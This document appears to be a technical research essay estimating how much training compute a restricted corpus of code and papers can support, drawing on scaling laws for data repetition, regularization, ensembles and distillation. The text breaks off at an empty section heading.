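OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about $3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That was already more than one compute-optimal pass over StarCoder2's data would use. For later models, Epoch AI estimates $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP for GPT-4, $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ for Llama 3.1 405B and $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ for xAI's Grok-3. The GPT-4 estimate, based on hardware and training time, is imprecise and too close to the limit for four passes over 2 trillion tokens to tell which is higher, but Llama 3.1 405B is clearly above that limit.

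Those four passes amount to 8 trillion tokens, which would support a model of 400 billion parameters, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Meta released that model in July 2024 after training it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the restricted run would use about half as much compute.

The gap to the largest runs is much wider. In 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. That is 26 times the limit for four passes over 2 trillion tokens and about three times the limit for four passes over 6 trillion. Companies seldom publish these figures, so larger runs may exist. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that the companies could publish them right away.

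However, the largest runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) explains that OpenAI got better results by putting more effort into post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. It estimates that new reasoning methods cut the pre-training compute needed for a given performance by roughly a factor of ten. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than about $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute.

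In December 2026, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year each took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic clarified that this includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov replied there that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, and considered $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP as a possible figure for Fable 5.0.

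The loosest version of a restricted corpus looks large enough to match the training compute of most Claude models, for which Anthropic gives an upper bound of $10^{26}$ FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, four passes over all public code and all papers would support $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. But this version relies on unlicensed code and paywalled papers. With only permissively licensed code and openly licensed papers, four passes would support about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, over 30 times less than Anthropic's upper bound.

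The result also depends on the kind of model. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Nesov guesses that the best ratio for one such design is 60 or 120 tokens per active parameter. At 60, the limit for the loosest corpus falls to $5.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer short of text might do better with a dense model, which uses every parameter on every token.

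Models also need less compute than they used to for the same performance. The startup Magic trained a model with roughly $1.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is about half of GPT-3's compute and the limit for permissively licensed code. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports that this model about matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open-weight model that took around 50 times as much compute. The comparison suits a restricted corpus because it measured how well each model predicted private code, research papers kept out of the training data and mathematical reasoning. With ten times more compute, close to the limit for 2 trillion tokens, Magic's model did better than every open base model it was compared with.

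So a training run that was at the frontier in 2022 might now produce a strong model of technical text. But Magic aimed to train cheaply, which doesn't necessarily reduce the data needed. A recipe that saves compute by training a small model on more tokens would exhaust a restricted corpus sooner.

### New papers and code grow too slowly

The limit is proportional to the square of the number of tokens, so as people write more, it rises faster than the corpus itself. If a corpus grows by a fraction $g$ each year, its limit is multiplied by $(1+g)^2$. A corpus of papers grows by about 2.5% a year, which raises its limit by about 5%. Public code grows by 17% to 31% a year, which raises its limit by 37% to 72%.

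By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. At current growth rates, the research literature would take about 33 years to raise the limit fivefold, and public code would take three to five. Neither corpus is therefore growing fast enough to keep up with training compute, though code is falling behind more slowly.

This assumes that the fivefold trend continues, and recent evidence on that is mixed. In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Nesov expected models of late 2026 to use about $7 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, which would require 260 trillion tokens at 60 tokens per parameter. The largest run known to Epoch AI used less than a tenth of that compute. But even at the fastest estimated rate of code growth, the supply of code would keep up only if training compute grew by less than 72% a year.

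### Which assumptions matter most

The next table starts from one pass over 2 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, which gives a limit of $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and changes one assumption at a time. The last column converts each change in the limit into time, assuming training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Change | Effect on the limit | Shift in date |
|---|---|---|
| Use only permissively licensed code and openly licensed papers (0.8 trillion tokens) | 6 times lower | 1.2 years earlier |
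| Use all public code and all papers (6 trillion tokens) | 9 times higher | 1.4 years later |
| Keep near-duplicate code | 1.1 to 2.3 times higher | 0.1 to 0.5 years later |
| Drop papers on people, and comments and documentation in code | 2.5 to 4 times lower | 0.6 to 0.8 years earlier |
| Train at 150 tokens per parameter | 7.5 times lower | 1.3 years earlier |
| Count four passes as fresh data | 16 times higher | 1.7 years later |

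License rules affect the limit on training scale the most. Moving from the strictest rules to the loosest increases the number of tokens by a factor of 7.6 and raises the limit by a factor of almost 60, or two and a half years. Repetition has the second-largest effect, if four passes are worth nearly four times the data. The number of tokens per parameter has a smaller effect than either, though researchers dispute it the most.

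Removing text about people sets a developer back less than a year, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a restricted corpus for safety. Respecting copyright causes a much larger setback and doesn't keep a system from learning about people.

Near-duplicates matter least, and the small gain from keeping them is smaller than it looks. A near-duplicate file is closer to a second pass over the same code than to new code, so counting both the duplicates and the four passes would count some of the benefit twice.

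These effects multiply. The strictest combination uses only permissively licensed code and open papers, removes text about people and trains at 150 tokens per parameter, which gives a limit of about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The loosest gives $1.7 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, about 15,000 times more, but training compute growing fivefold a year would cover that gap in only six years. Technical books could raise the upper limit further. If the world has 2 trillion tokens of them, which is a guess, and a developer could get them all, four passes over the whole corpus, including the books, would support $3.1 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, which is less than Grok-3 used in early 2025.

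### Epoch AI's forecast and its revision

The best-known forecast of when text will run out has changed a great deal, and most of the reasons don't apply to a restricted corpus. In the first version, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) distinguished ordinary web text from high-quality text, which had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or upvotes. They estimated the amount of text in code, papers and digitized books, and assumed that these sources made up 30% to 50% of all high-quality text, the same share as in three large training sets. This gave a total of 9 trillion words of high-quality text, which Epoch AI later described as about 10 trillion tokens.

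Training sets were doubling every 16 months, while high-quality text grew by only 4% to 5% a year. Villalobos and colleagues therefore expected developers to use up the stock of high-quality text in 2024. An earlier, more pessimistic blog post that they cite concluded that the stock could not support a model more than 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Such a model needs about 2.2 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter.

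The 2022 forecast's ranges for code and papers add up to between 0.9 and 5.2 trillion words, or roughly 1.2 to 7 trillion tokens, which is close to the 2 to 6 trillion used above. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would provide, because both estimates of the number of papers start from the same count of 114 million in 2014.

In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues raised the stock to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80% chance that developers would use it all up between 2026 and 2032. If developers trained compute-optimally, this would happen at about $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which they expected in 2028. Two findings explain most of the increase:

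1. Carefully filtered web text had turned out to train models better than curated collections of books and papers. Because the web is so much larger, this raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold.
2. Developers could train on the same text several times without much loss of quality, which raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

The first increase doesn't apply to a restricted corpus, which excludes general web pages, even well-filtered ones. Technical web pages are still allowed, but there are few of them. FineMath 3+, for example, has 34 billion tokens. The second increase does apply, and it raises 2 trillion tokens to an effective stock of 4 to 10 trillion. This puts the limit between $5 \times 10^{24}$ and $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, still less than the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

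A restricted corpus would therefore still run out roughly when the 2022 timetable projected. Four passes over it provide 8 trillion tokens. The revised stock of general text is nearly 40 times as large and would support about 1,400 times as much compute, so it would last four or five years longer if training compute grows fivefold a year.

The other reserve in the 2024 paper, text from private messages and closed social platforms, is also unavailable to a restricted corpus. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that it could bring the total to 3 quadrillion tokens and postpone the shortage by about a year and a half, but they doubted that developers would use it, for reasons of privacy, quality and access. Nearly all of it is also conversation of the kind a restricted corpus is meant to exclude.

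The revised dates also depend on how many tokens per parameter developers use. At five times the compute-optimal number, Villalobos and colleagues expect the stock to run out in 2027 instead of 2028. A ratio five times higher uses up the data at one-fifth of the training compute, a difference of one year's growth in compute. Code runs out early at 150 tokens per parameter for the same reason.

Epoch AI appears not to have revised the forecast since June 2024. The forecast's limit of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP is 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, so fivefold growth a year from there would still reach it in mid-2028. Nesov recently guessed that Anthropic's next larger model, which he expects to start training in January 2027, will use only $1.5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. If he is right and other developers train at a similar scale, general text could last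 beyond 2028, and developers who use it would keep their data advantage for longer.

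## How many times a restricted corpus can be repeated

A developer can train on the same corpus about four times and do nearly as well as with four times as much text. Further passes add less and less, and eventually the model memorizes the corpus and gets worse at predicting new text. For a restricted corpus, that could happen after five passes or after more than fifteen, depending mainly on how large the model is relative to the corpus and how strongly the developer limits memorization. Some experiments found that small corpora can be repeated more often, but those experiments relied on fresh general text, which a restricted corpus excludes.

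### What a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, mostly on web text, to measure the value of repeated data. The largest had about 9 billion parameters, and the longest run processed 900 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they kept the model size and the number of tokens processed constant and varied only how much of the text was new. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens. With 44 passes over 4 billion tokens, the loss began to rise partway through training.

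They summarized the results by replacing the number of training tokens in the Chinchilla law with a smaller number, the effective data:

$$D' = U\left(1 + R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right)\right)$$

Here $U$ is the number of unique tokens and $R$ is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of epochs. The formula assumes that each pass is worth a fixed fraction less than the one before. The constant $R^*$ sets that fraction, and their fit gave about 15.4, which means that each pass loses about 6% of its value. Four epochs have $R = 3$, so they are worth

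$$1 + 15.4\left(1 - e^{-3/15.4}\right) \approx 3.7$$

passes over fresh text. The table applies the formula to the 2-trillion-token corpus of code and papers. The last column gives the compute-optimal run on fresh text, at 20 tokens per parameter, that would use as many tokens as the effective data.

| Epochs | Worth in fresh passes | Effective tokens | Equivalent run on fresh text (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
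| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 trillion | $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.9 trillion | $4.6 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 4 | 3.7 | 7.5 trillion | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 8 | 6.6 | 13 trillion | $5.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 16 | 10.6 | 21 trillion | $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| No limit | 16.4 | 33 trillion | $3.2 \times 10^{26}$ |

Counting four passes as 3.7 instead of 4 lowers the limit on training compute only slightly, from $1.9 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The discount becomes large with more passes. Nesov's twenty passes would be worth about twelve, so they would support about 140 times the compute of a single pass instead of 400 times. Even with endless repetition, this corpus would support less than the $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

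These figures are optimistic in two ways. Muennighoff and colleagues apply a similar discount to parameters when a model is larger than its unique data calls for, and the table leaves out that discount. Also, the loss in their formula can level off but never rise, so the formula can't show when a developer should stop repeating the data.

With nearly unlimited compute, however, a developer could get much more from a small corpus than one pass provides. With 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues got the lowest loss by using 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs as a compute-optimal single pass. This more than halved the loss but took about 7,000 times the compute. Applying the same multiple to 2 trillion tokens would take about $8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, more than ten times the largest known training run.

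"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" also tested whether code can replace missing prose, which matters because the 2-trillion figure combines code and papers. Python could fill up to half of the training data without lowering the average score on 19 language tasks. The paper concluded that doubling the data with code and repeating everything four times should work as well as having eight times the original text. A restricted corpus can't be doubled this way because its token count already includes the code. The result still suggests that it can be useful to train on code and papers together.

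All of this applies to repeating a whole dataset. Repeating a small part of it many times can do more damage. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an experiment by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating 0.1% of the training data a hundred times made a model significantly worse. A developer should therefore remove near-duplicate code before repeating the rest.

### When repetition does harm

Lovelace and colleagues measured the harm separately from the benefit. They trained hundreds of models on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the Chinchilla law to the single-epoch runs and used it to predict what the other runs would have achieved if every repeated token had been new. The gap between this prediction and the actual loss is the cost of repetition. The simplest formula that described it well has one new constant, $P$:

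$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{\left(U(1+R)\right)^{\beta}} + P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}$$

The third term counts repeated tokens as if they were new, so repetition keeps lowering the data penalty. The last term adds to the loss with each repeat, in proportion to parameters per unique token. A model with more parameters per token can memorize its corpus more easily, so it overfits sooner. On runs with more than one epoch, this formula explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula.

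Suppose that a developer makes $K$ passes and chooses a model that processes 20 tokens per parameter in total. The model then has $K/20$ parameters per unique token, and the overfitting penalty is

$$P \cdot (K-1) \cdot \frac{K}{20}$$

With $P$ at its fitted value of 0.023, the penalty is 0.014 after four passes and 0.28 after sixteen. For comparison, Chinchilla's penalties for limited size and limited data added up to 0.156. So the penalty for four passes is small, but the penalty for sixteen would be larger than any gain a developer could hope to get from them.

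Muennighoff and colleagues trained an 8.7-billion-parameter model for four epochs with almost exactly these proportions. Its loss was 0.5% (roughly 0.01) higher than with fresh data, close to the predicted 0.014. The agreement is encouraging because the model was about eight times larger than any Lovelace and colleagues used to fit the formula.

The evidence is less consistent for larger numbers of passes. When Lovelace and colleagues fitted the same formula to all of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs, $P$ was 0.0029, about an eighth of the value from their own runs. At that value, the penalty after sixteen passes would be 0.034, and repeating a corpus that often could be worthwhile. The choice of web text probably doesn't explain the difference, since switching to a more heavily filtered collection changed $P$ by only 5%. But the two sets of experiments used different model designs and training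 settings, and some of Muennighoff and colleagues' runs lasted up to 64 passes.

A version with four new constants fits Lovelace and colleagues' runs even better, but it is unreliable for large models because those runs used models with at most about a billion parameters. For a 400-billion-parameter model trained for four passes over 2 trillion tokens, the constants for ordinary training imply a penalty of 0.25, while those for training with strong regularization imply less than 0.001.

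### Larger models or more epochs

With a fixed corpus and compute budget, a developer can train a small model for many epochs or a large one for a few. To test which is better, Lovelace and colleagues used three scaling laws to choose the model size and number of epochs, then trained each resulting model. The table gives each model's perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of its loss, so lower is better.

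| Unique tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Chinchilla law | Muennighoff and colleagues | Lovelace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | $5 \times 10^{18}$ | 25.31 (280M parameters, 12 epochs) | 23.91 (500M, 7 epochs) | 22.90 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | $1 \times 10^{19}$ | 18.95 (390M, 8 epochs) | 18.65 (550M, 6 epochs) | 18.48 (700M, 5 epochs) |
| 500 million | $2 \times 10^{19}$ | 20.44 (700M, 10 epochs) | 19.34 (950M, 7 epochs) | 17.73 (2.2B, 3 epochs) |

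The largest model trained for the fewest epochs performed best each time. On the 500-million-token dataset, doubling the compute made the models chosen using the two older laws worse, because some of the extra compute went into additional passes over the data, which hurt performance.

Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised spending extra compute mostly on more epochs. Lovelace and colleagues traced this advice to the basic Chinchilla constants in the formula behind it, which came from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments. These constants fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs poorly. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted them to those runs, the formula also recommended larger models and fewer epochs.

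However, Muennighoff and colleagues tested their advice directly by training two models with equal compute on 25 billion unique tokens. One had 6.3 billion parameters and trained for 9.7 epochs, and the other had 8.7 billion and trained for 7.1. The smaller model had the lower loss, 2.359 compared with 2.376.

The two tests used very different numbers of parameters per unique token. All the winning models in the table had more than one. Muennighoff and colleagues' two models had about a quarter and a third, which is much closer to what a developer with trillions of tokens would use. For example, four passes over 2 trillion tokens at the usual ratio of training tokens to parameters would give a fifth. In that range the choice seems to matter little, since the two losses differed by less than 1%. The case for larger models becomes strong when compute is very plentiful relative to the corpus.

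### Strong weight decay allows more passes

The strong weight decay that lowers $P$ by about 70% is ten times the standard strength. With 250 million unique tokens, Lovelace and colleagues found that its benefit grew as they increased compute:

| Compute (FLOP) | Perplexity, standard weight decay | Perplexity, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| $3 \times 10^{18}$ | 23.38 (6 epochs) | 22.93 (6 epochs) |
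| $5 \times 10^{18}$ | 22.91 (5 epochs) | 21.66 (6 epochs) |
| $1 \times 10^{19}$ | 23.13 (2 epochs) | 20.34 (6 epochs) |

More than tripling the compute barely helped with standard weight decay, even though each model was trained as the law recommended. With strong weight decay, the models kept improving, and the recommended number of epochs stayed at six.

Strong weight decay raises the loss when data is fresh, so it helps only when compute is plentiful relative to the corpus. The predicted crossover, above which it helps, was about $3.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP with 250 million tokens and about $10^{19}$ FLOP with 500 million. At 20 tokens per parameter, these are roughly 170 and 130 times the compute of a single pass. If the same multiples held for 2 trillion tokens, the crossover would be near $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Four passes at that ratio use only 16 times the compute of one pass, so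 a developer who stops there probably has little need for strong weight decay. Other methods, such as ensembles and diffusion language models, may allow still more repetition.

### Small corpora last longer in a mixture

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, trained over 2,000 models with 101 to 805 million parameters on mixtures of scarce text and fresh general text. The scarce text was German, French or Swahili in some runs and mathematical web pages, scientific papers or Wikipedia in others. They found that models could train on the scarce text 15 to 20 times before further repetition made them worse at predicting it.

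Their formula for effective data shows why mixtures behave differently:

$$D_{\text{eff}} = (1-h)T + \tau\, U\left(1 + r_1\left(1 - e^{-(K-1)/r_1}\right)\right)$$

$T$ is the total number of tokens processed, $h$ is the share that comes from the scarce corpus, and $K$ is the number of passes over that corpus. The constant $\tau$ is the value of a scarce token relative to a general one, and $r_1$ corresponds to $R^*$. The second term levels off as $K$ grows, but the first keeps growing because the general text is always new. If all the training text is repeated, $h$ is 1 and the first term disappears. The remaining term is the same as Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for a single repeated source, apart from the constants.

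These experiments often used a very large share of general text. With 50 million German tokens, the best mixture was 9.5% German for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for a 539-million-parameter model. A model whose training data is over 90% new English text has little opportunity to fit the details of a few German documents, which is why Sedova and colleagues describe the general text as a regularizer.

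They also ranked web documents by quality and compared repeating the top 1% with using the next 9%. After 30 billion tokens, the next 9% gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the repeated top 1%. If technical text behaves the same way, a developer would do better to admit more papers than to repeat the best ones many times. That conflicts with the safety case for a restricted corpus, which favors strict selection.

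### Why another study found only about five passes

Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, also mixed repeated text with fresh web text, but found much lower limits. They tested one to seven passes over four kinds of text:

| Repeated text | Best number of passes |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 5 to 6 |
| Code | 4 to 5 |
| Wikipedia | 3 to 4 |
| Medical text | 3 to 4 |

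In a separate test, Li and colleagues fixed the share of training that each kind of text received and replaced some of its unique tokens with repeats. Four passes over mathematics did almost as well as four times as much unique text, but with Wikipedia the loss rose sharply after two passes. Replacing unique code with repeats also raised the loss, which is a problem for a restricted corpus made up mostly of code. They found that more predictable kinds of text can generally be repeated more, but this pattern is only suggestive because it is based on four kinds of text.

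Part of the disagreement with Sedova and colleagues probably comes from the size of the scarce corpus relative to the whole run. Li and colleagues' unique domain text made up 2.5% to 10% of the tokens processed. In many of Sedova and colleagues' runs it was well under 1%, so each repeat displaced little general text. When they combined scientific papers with Wikipedia, the best number of passes was about 30 for the smallest corpora and below seven for the largest, which together made up 10% of the run. The figure for the largest corpora agrees with Li and colleagues' range, but the true optimum could have been higher, because Sedova and colleagues capped the repeated share at 60% of training, which allowed at most six passes over those corpora.

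Corpus size doesn't fully explain the differences between the experiments, because Li and colleagues found almost the same best number of passes at 2.5%, 5% and 10%. The experiments also used different texts, optimizers and training settings. Li and colleagues showed that lowering the learning rate from an earlier point in training is enough to reduce the number of passes a model tolerates.

Sedova and colleagues found that larger models do best with fewer passes, although they still reach a lower loss. Li and colleagues also found that larger models do best with fewer passes when the amount of data is held constant. The best number of passes rose slightly with model size when they instead increased the training tokens in proportion to the parameters, which also increased the amount of unique domain text. A developer with a restricted corpus can't add unique text whenever the model grows,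 so the less favorable result, that larger models do best with fewer passes, is the relevant one.

Both studies used fresh general text to limit overfitting, which a restricted corpus doesn't have. Results from single-source training are therefore a better guide than either study to how many times most of its text can be repeated.

The exception is a small part of the corpus, which a developer could repeat while using the larger part as fresh text. For example, six passes over the 88 billion tokens of openly licensed papers and one pass over 0.7 trillion tokens of permissively licensed code come to about 1.2 trillion tokens. The papers would make up 43% of the training tokens, and their unique text 7%, which is within the range that Li and colleagues tested. A developer could repeat formal proofs in a similar way. Neither study used code as the fresh text, so it is a guess that this approach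 would work, and it would stop working once the developer started to repeat the code.

### Whether larger corpora tolerate more passes

The effective-data formula assumes that four passes over a corpus match one pass over 3.7 times as much data, whether the corpus has a billion tokens or a trillion. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*. They studied linear regression, a much simpler kind of learning than language modeling, in which one can calculate the effect of repetition exactly, and asked how much larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match $K$ passes over the original.

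They proved that when $K$ is small, the answer is about $K$ times larger, so each repeat is worth nearly as much as new data. As $K$ grows, the multiple levels off at a maximum, which in the standard case grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. In a model where some features are common and most are rare, as in natural language, the maximum can grow faster, as a power of the size. Intuitively, a model overfits by learning accidental features of its examples, and fewer of these survive averaging over a larger dataset.

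They checked the idea on a language model with 0.3 billion parameters, which they trained for 100 epochs on datasets of 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. For each dataset, they found the number of epochs at which repeated text was worth only 75% as much as the same amount of fresh text. This number grew with the size of the dataset:

$$K \approx 0.80 \log U + 5.21$$

where $U$ is in billions of tokens. If the logarithm is natural, as seems likely, the formula gives about five epochs for a billion tokens and eleven for 2 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula also reaches 75% at about eleven epochs, but for a corpus of any size. So the two roughly agree about a restricted corpus of 2 trillion tokens, though Yan and colleagues' formula has to be extrapolated a thousandfold to get there.

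Their result may also have come from keeping the model the same size throughout, which gave it 1.5 parameters per unique token on the smallest dataset and 0.15 on the largest. The overfitting penalty in Lovelace and colleagues' formula depends on this ratio, so the formula also predicts less overfitting on the larger datasets. If this explanation is right, a developer who trains a larger model on a larger corpus would lose much of the advantage. The logarithmic growth in the theory also depends on a constant learning rate. Yan and colleagues show that when the rate falls during training, as is common, the benefit of repetition may have a fixed ceiling however large the dataset is.

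### What happened in real training runs

Galactica, a family of science models, is the closest published example of repeating a restricted corpus. Its developers trained the models for about 4.25 passes, or epochs, over 106 billion unique tokens of mostly scientific text and some code. *Galactica* (2022) reports that performance on downstream tasks improved with repetition and that the loss on new text fell through four epochs for every model size, although for the two largest models, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, it leveled off or rose for a while before falling again. At the start of the fifth epoch, the 120-billion-parameter model's loss jumped on every kind of text, and the developers stopped training.

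They may have stopped too soon. In the journal version of their paper, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) report similar jumps in loss at the start of new epochs in their runs. The jumps were temporary, and the loss then continued to fall.

Galactica's developers had no comparable run on 450 billion fresh tokens, so their results show that repetition helped but not how much better fresh tokens would have been. The difference could have been considerable, because the largest model had 1.1 parameters for every unique token. Lovelace and colleagues' formula gives it an overfitting penalty of about 0.08, nearly six times that of a model with the usual proportions after four passes. A falling loss doesn't rule out a large penalty, because the loss can fall even while repetition makes each further token less useful.

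Muennighoff and colleagues calculated that a model with 40 billion parameters, trained for 12.75 epochs with the same compute, would have done better. Lovelace and colleagues' formula, with their constants, predicts that the smaller model would have ended with a higher loss, because the extra epochs would have done more harm than the smaller size prevented. Nobody has trained the smaller model to test these predictions.

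StarCoder2 shows that four or five passes also work at a much larger scale. Lozhkov and colleagues trained its three models on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, counting repeats, and Muennighoff and colleagues cite it as a success for repetition at that scale. But it was an easy test, because even the largest model, with 15 billion parameters, had only 0.016 parameters per unique token. That is less than a tenth of the ratio in a compute-optimal run of four passes, so one would expect very little overfitting. The dataset also had too little cleaned code to train a comparison model on 4.3 trillion fresh tokens. Google DeepMind went much further, pretraining AlphaProof with dozens of passes over code and mathematics.

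Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters on the Common Pile. Comma 1T processed one trillion tokens and Comma 2T two trillion. Both were competitive with Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which were trained on unlicensed text with similar compute budgets. The Common Pile includes general text, such as public-domain books, so neither model was trained only on mathematics, science and code.

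The trillion-token run went through most of the research papers six times, so the longer run went through them about twelve times if it kept the same proportions. The results don't isolate the effect of these repeats, but they show that a developer can train a competitive small model while repeating the best sources well beyond four times, as long as other text makes up much of the training data.

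## Training methods that get more from a fixed corpus

With plenty of compute, a developer can get more from a fixed corpus than repetition alone provides. In tests, better regularization, ensembles and diffusion language models have each matched ordinary training on two to ten times as much text. But those tests used corpora of 100 million to 10 billion tokens, and the methods took hundreds or thousands of times the compute of one compute-optimal pass. On a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, even the least compute-intensive of these runs would need slightly more compute than the largest known training run used.

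### Tuning weight decay for each model size

Kim and colleagues simulated a data shortage by using only 200 million tokens of web text, about as much as 2,000 books. With the usual approach of making more passes over the text and adding parameters, their lowest loss was about 3.75, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

These models used the standard weight decay of 0.1. The team then searched for the best weight decay, learning rate and number of passes separately for each model size. The two largest models did best with a weight decay of 3.2, about thirty times the standard value, and eight passes. With these settings, larger models always did better, and the loss followed

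$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The separate searches were essential. When the team reused the smallest model's weight decay for the larger ones, the loss no longer fell steadily with size. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fit a law that assumes one training recipe for all sizes. It implies that every corpus has a model size beyond which the loss gets worse, even with unlimited compute.

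The 3.43 in the formula is the loss that an infinitely large model would reach. Kim and colleagues compare recipes by such limits because a single run only shows which recipe is better at one budget. With unlimited compute, the best recipe is the one whose loss levels off lowest, even if another improves faster at first. Nobody can train an infinitely large model to check these limits. Repeating the fit with different random seeds moved the limit by at most 0.02, but the team still advises treating these limits as rough estimates.

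### Why several models beat one large one

The $K$ models in each of Kim and colleagues' ensembles differed only in their random starting parameters and the order of the data. The ensemble's probability for a token is the geometric average of its members' probabilities, rescaled to add up to one:

$$p(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)\right)$$

Three models with 300 million parameters each already did better than 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The table gives the limit for each recipe, and the last column shows how many times more data the usual recipe would need to match it.

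| Recipe | Estimated lowest loss | Data saving |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recipe, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1 |
| One infinitely large model, tuned weight decay | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| Infinitely many 300-million-parameter models | 3.34 | Not reported |
| The same, with settings tuned for the ensemble | 3.27 | Not reported |
| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 3.17 | 5.17 |

Kim and colleagues take their explanation from earlier theoretical work on image classifiers. Training data often contains several clues that point to the same answer. A single model tends to learn one of them, and once it fits its training examples, little in training pushes it to learn the rest. Models with different random starts learn different clues, and averaging combines them. Training the models jointly seems to lose this benefit, since ten models trained together as one had a loss only 0.02 lower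 than a single model.

*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) attributes much of the late rise in loss to random variation between models. Averaging reduces this variation, so an ensemble can train for longer before its loss starts to rise. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that the best ensembles usually had members trained with twice as many passes and half as much weight decay as the best single model. The average was better even though each member was somewhat overfitted.

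The team calculated the 5.17-fold saving by running the usual recipe on 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens and estimating how much data it would need to reach a loss of 3.17. The estimate, about a billion tokens, is within the range they tested. The 3.17 figure is less certain because it assumes infinitely many infinitely large models. The best ensemble they actually trained, made up of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, gave a 3.75-fold saving.

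### Compressing an ensemble into one model

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to run as one of its members. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, avoids most of this compute. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a single new 300-million-parameter model on this text mixed with the original corpus. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model of that size trained without distillation. The distilled model therefore kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage with an eighth of the parameters.

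A model can outperform a teacher of its own size. A student trained on a mixture of the original corpus and text generated by a single 300-million-parameter teacher reached a loss of 3.44, compared with the teacher's 3.71. The original text was essential, since a student trained only on the teacher's text reached a loss of 4.07.

Distillation relies on model-written text, but here the teacher model was trained only on the corpus, so a developer could use distillation with a restricted corpus without bringing in general text.

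### The larger saving on mathematics

Kim and colleagues also report a 17.5-fold saving on mathematical text. They took 4 billion tokens from a 73-billion-token collection of mathematical web pages and continued training Llama 3.2 3B, an existing Meta model with about 3 billion parameters. The scores are averages over three sets of mathematics problems:

| Training on mathematical text | Average score |
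|---|---|
| None | 24.3% |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5% |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches, four passes | 35.8% |
| Ensemble of eight such models | 40.6% |
| 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2% |

Llama was already trained on general text, so a developer with a restricted corpus can't start from it. The fivefold saving is a better guide for that developer because those models were trained from scratch. Part of the 17.5-fold saving also comes from the smaller batches (groups of examples the model processes between updates), which the 73-billion-token run didn't use.

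A developer could try something similar within a restricted corpus by training one model on all the code and papers, then making an ensemble from further training on the mathematics. Kim and colleagues did not test this. If it worked, it might not need distillation. When they averaged the parameters of the eight mathematics models, the resulting single model scored 41.3%, slightly better than the ensemble. Averaging failed badly for models trained from scratch, probably because they don't share a starting point.

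### Contests and follow-up work in 2026

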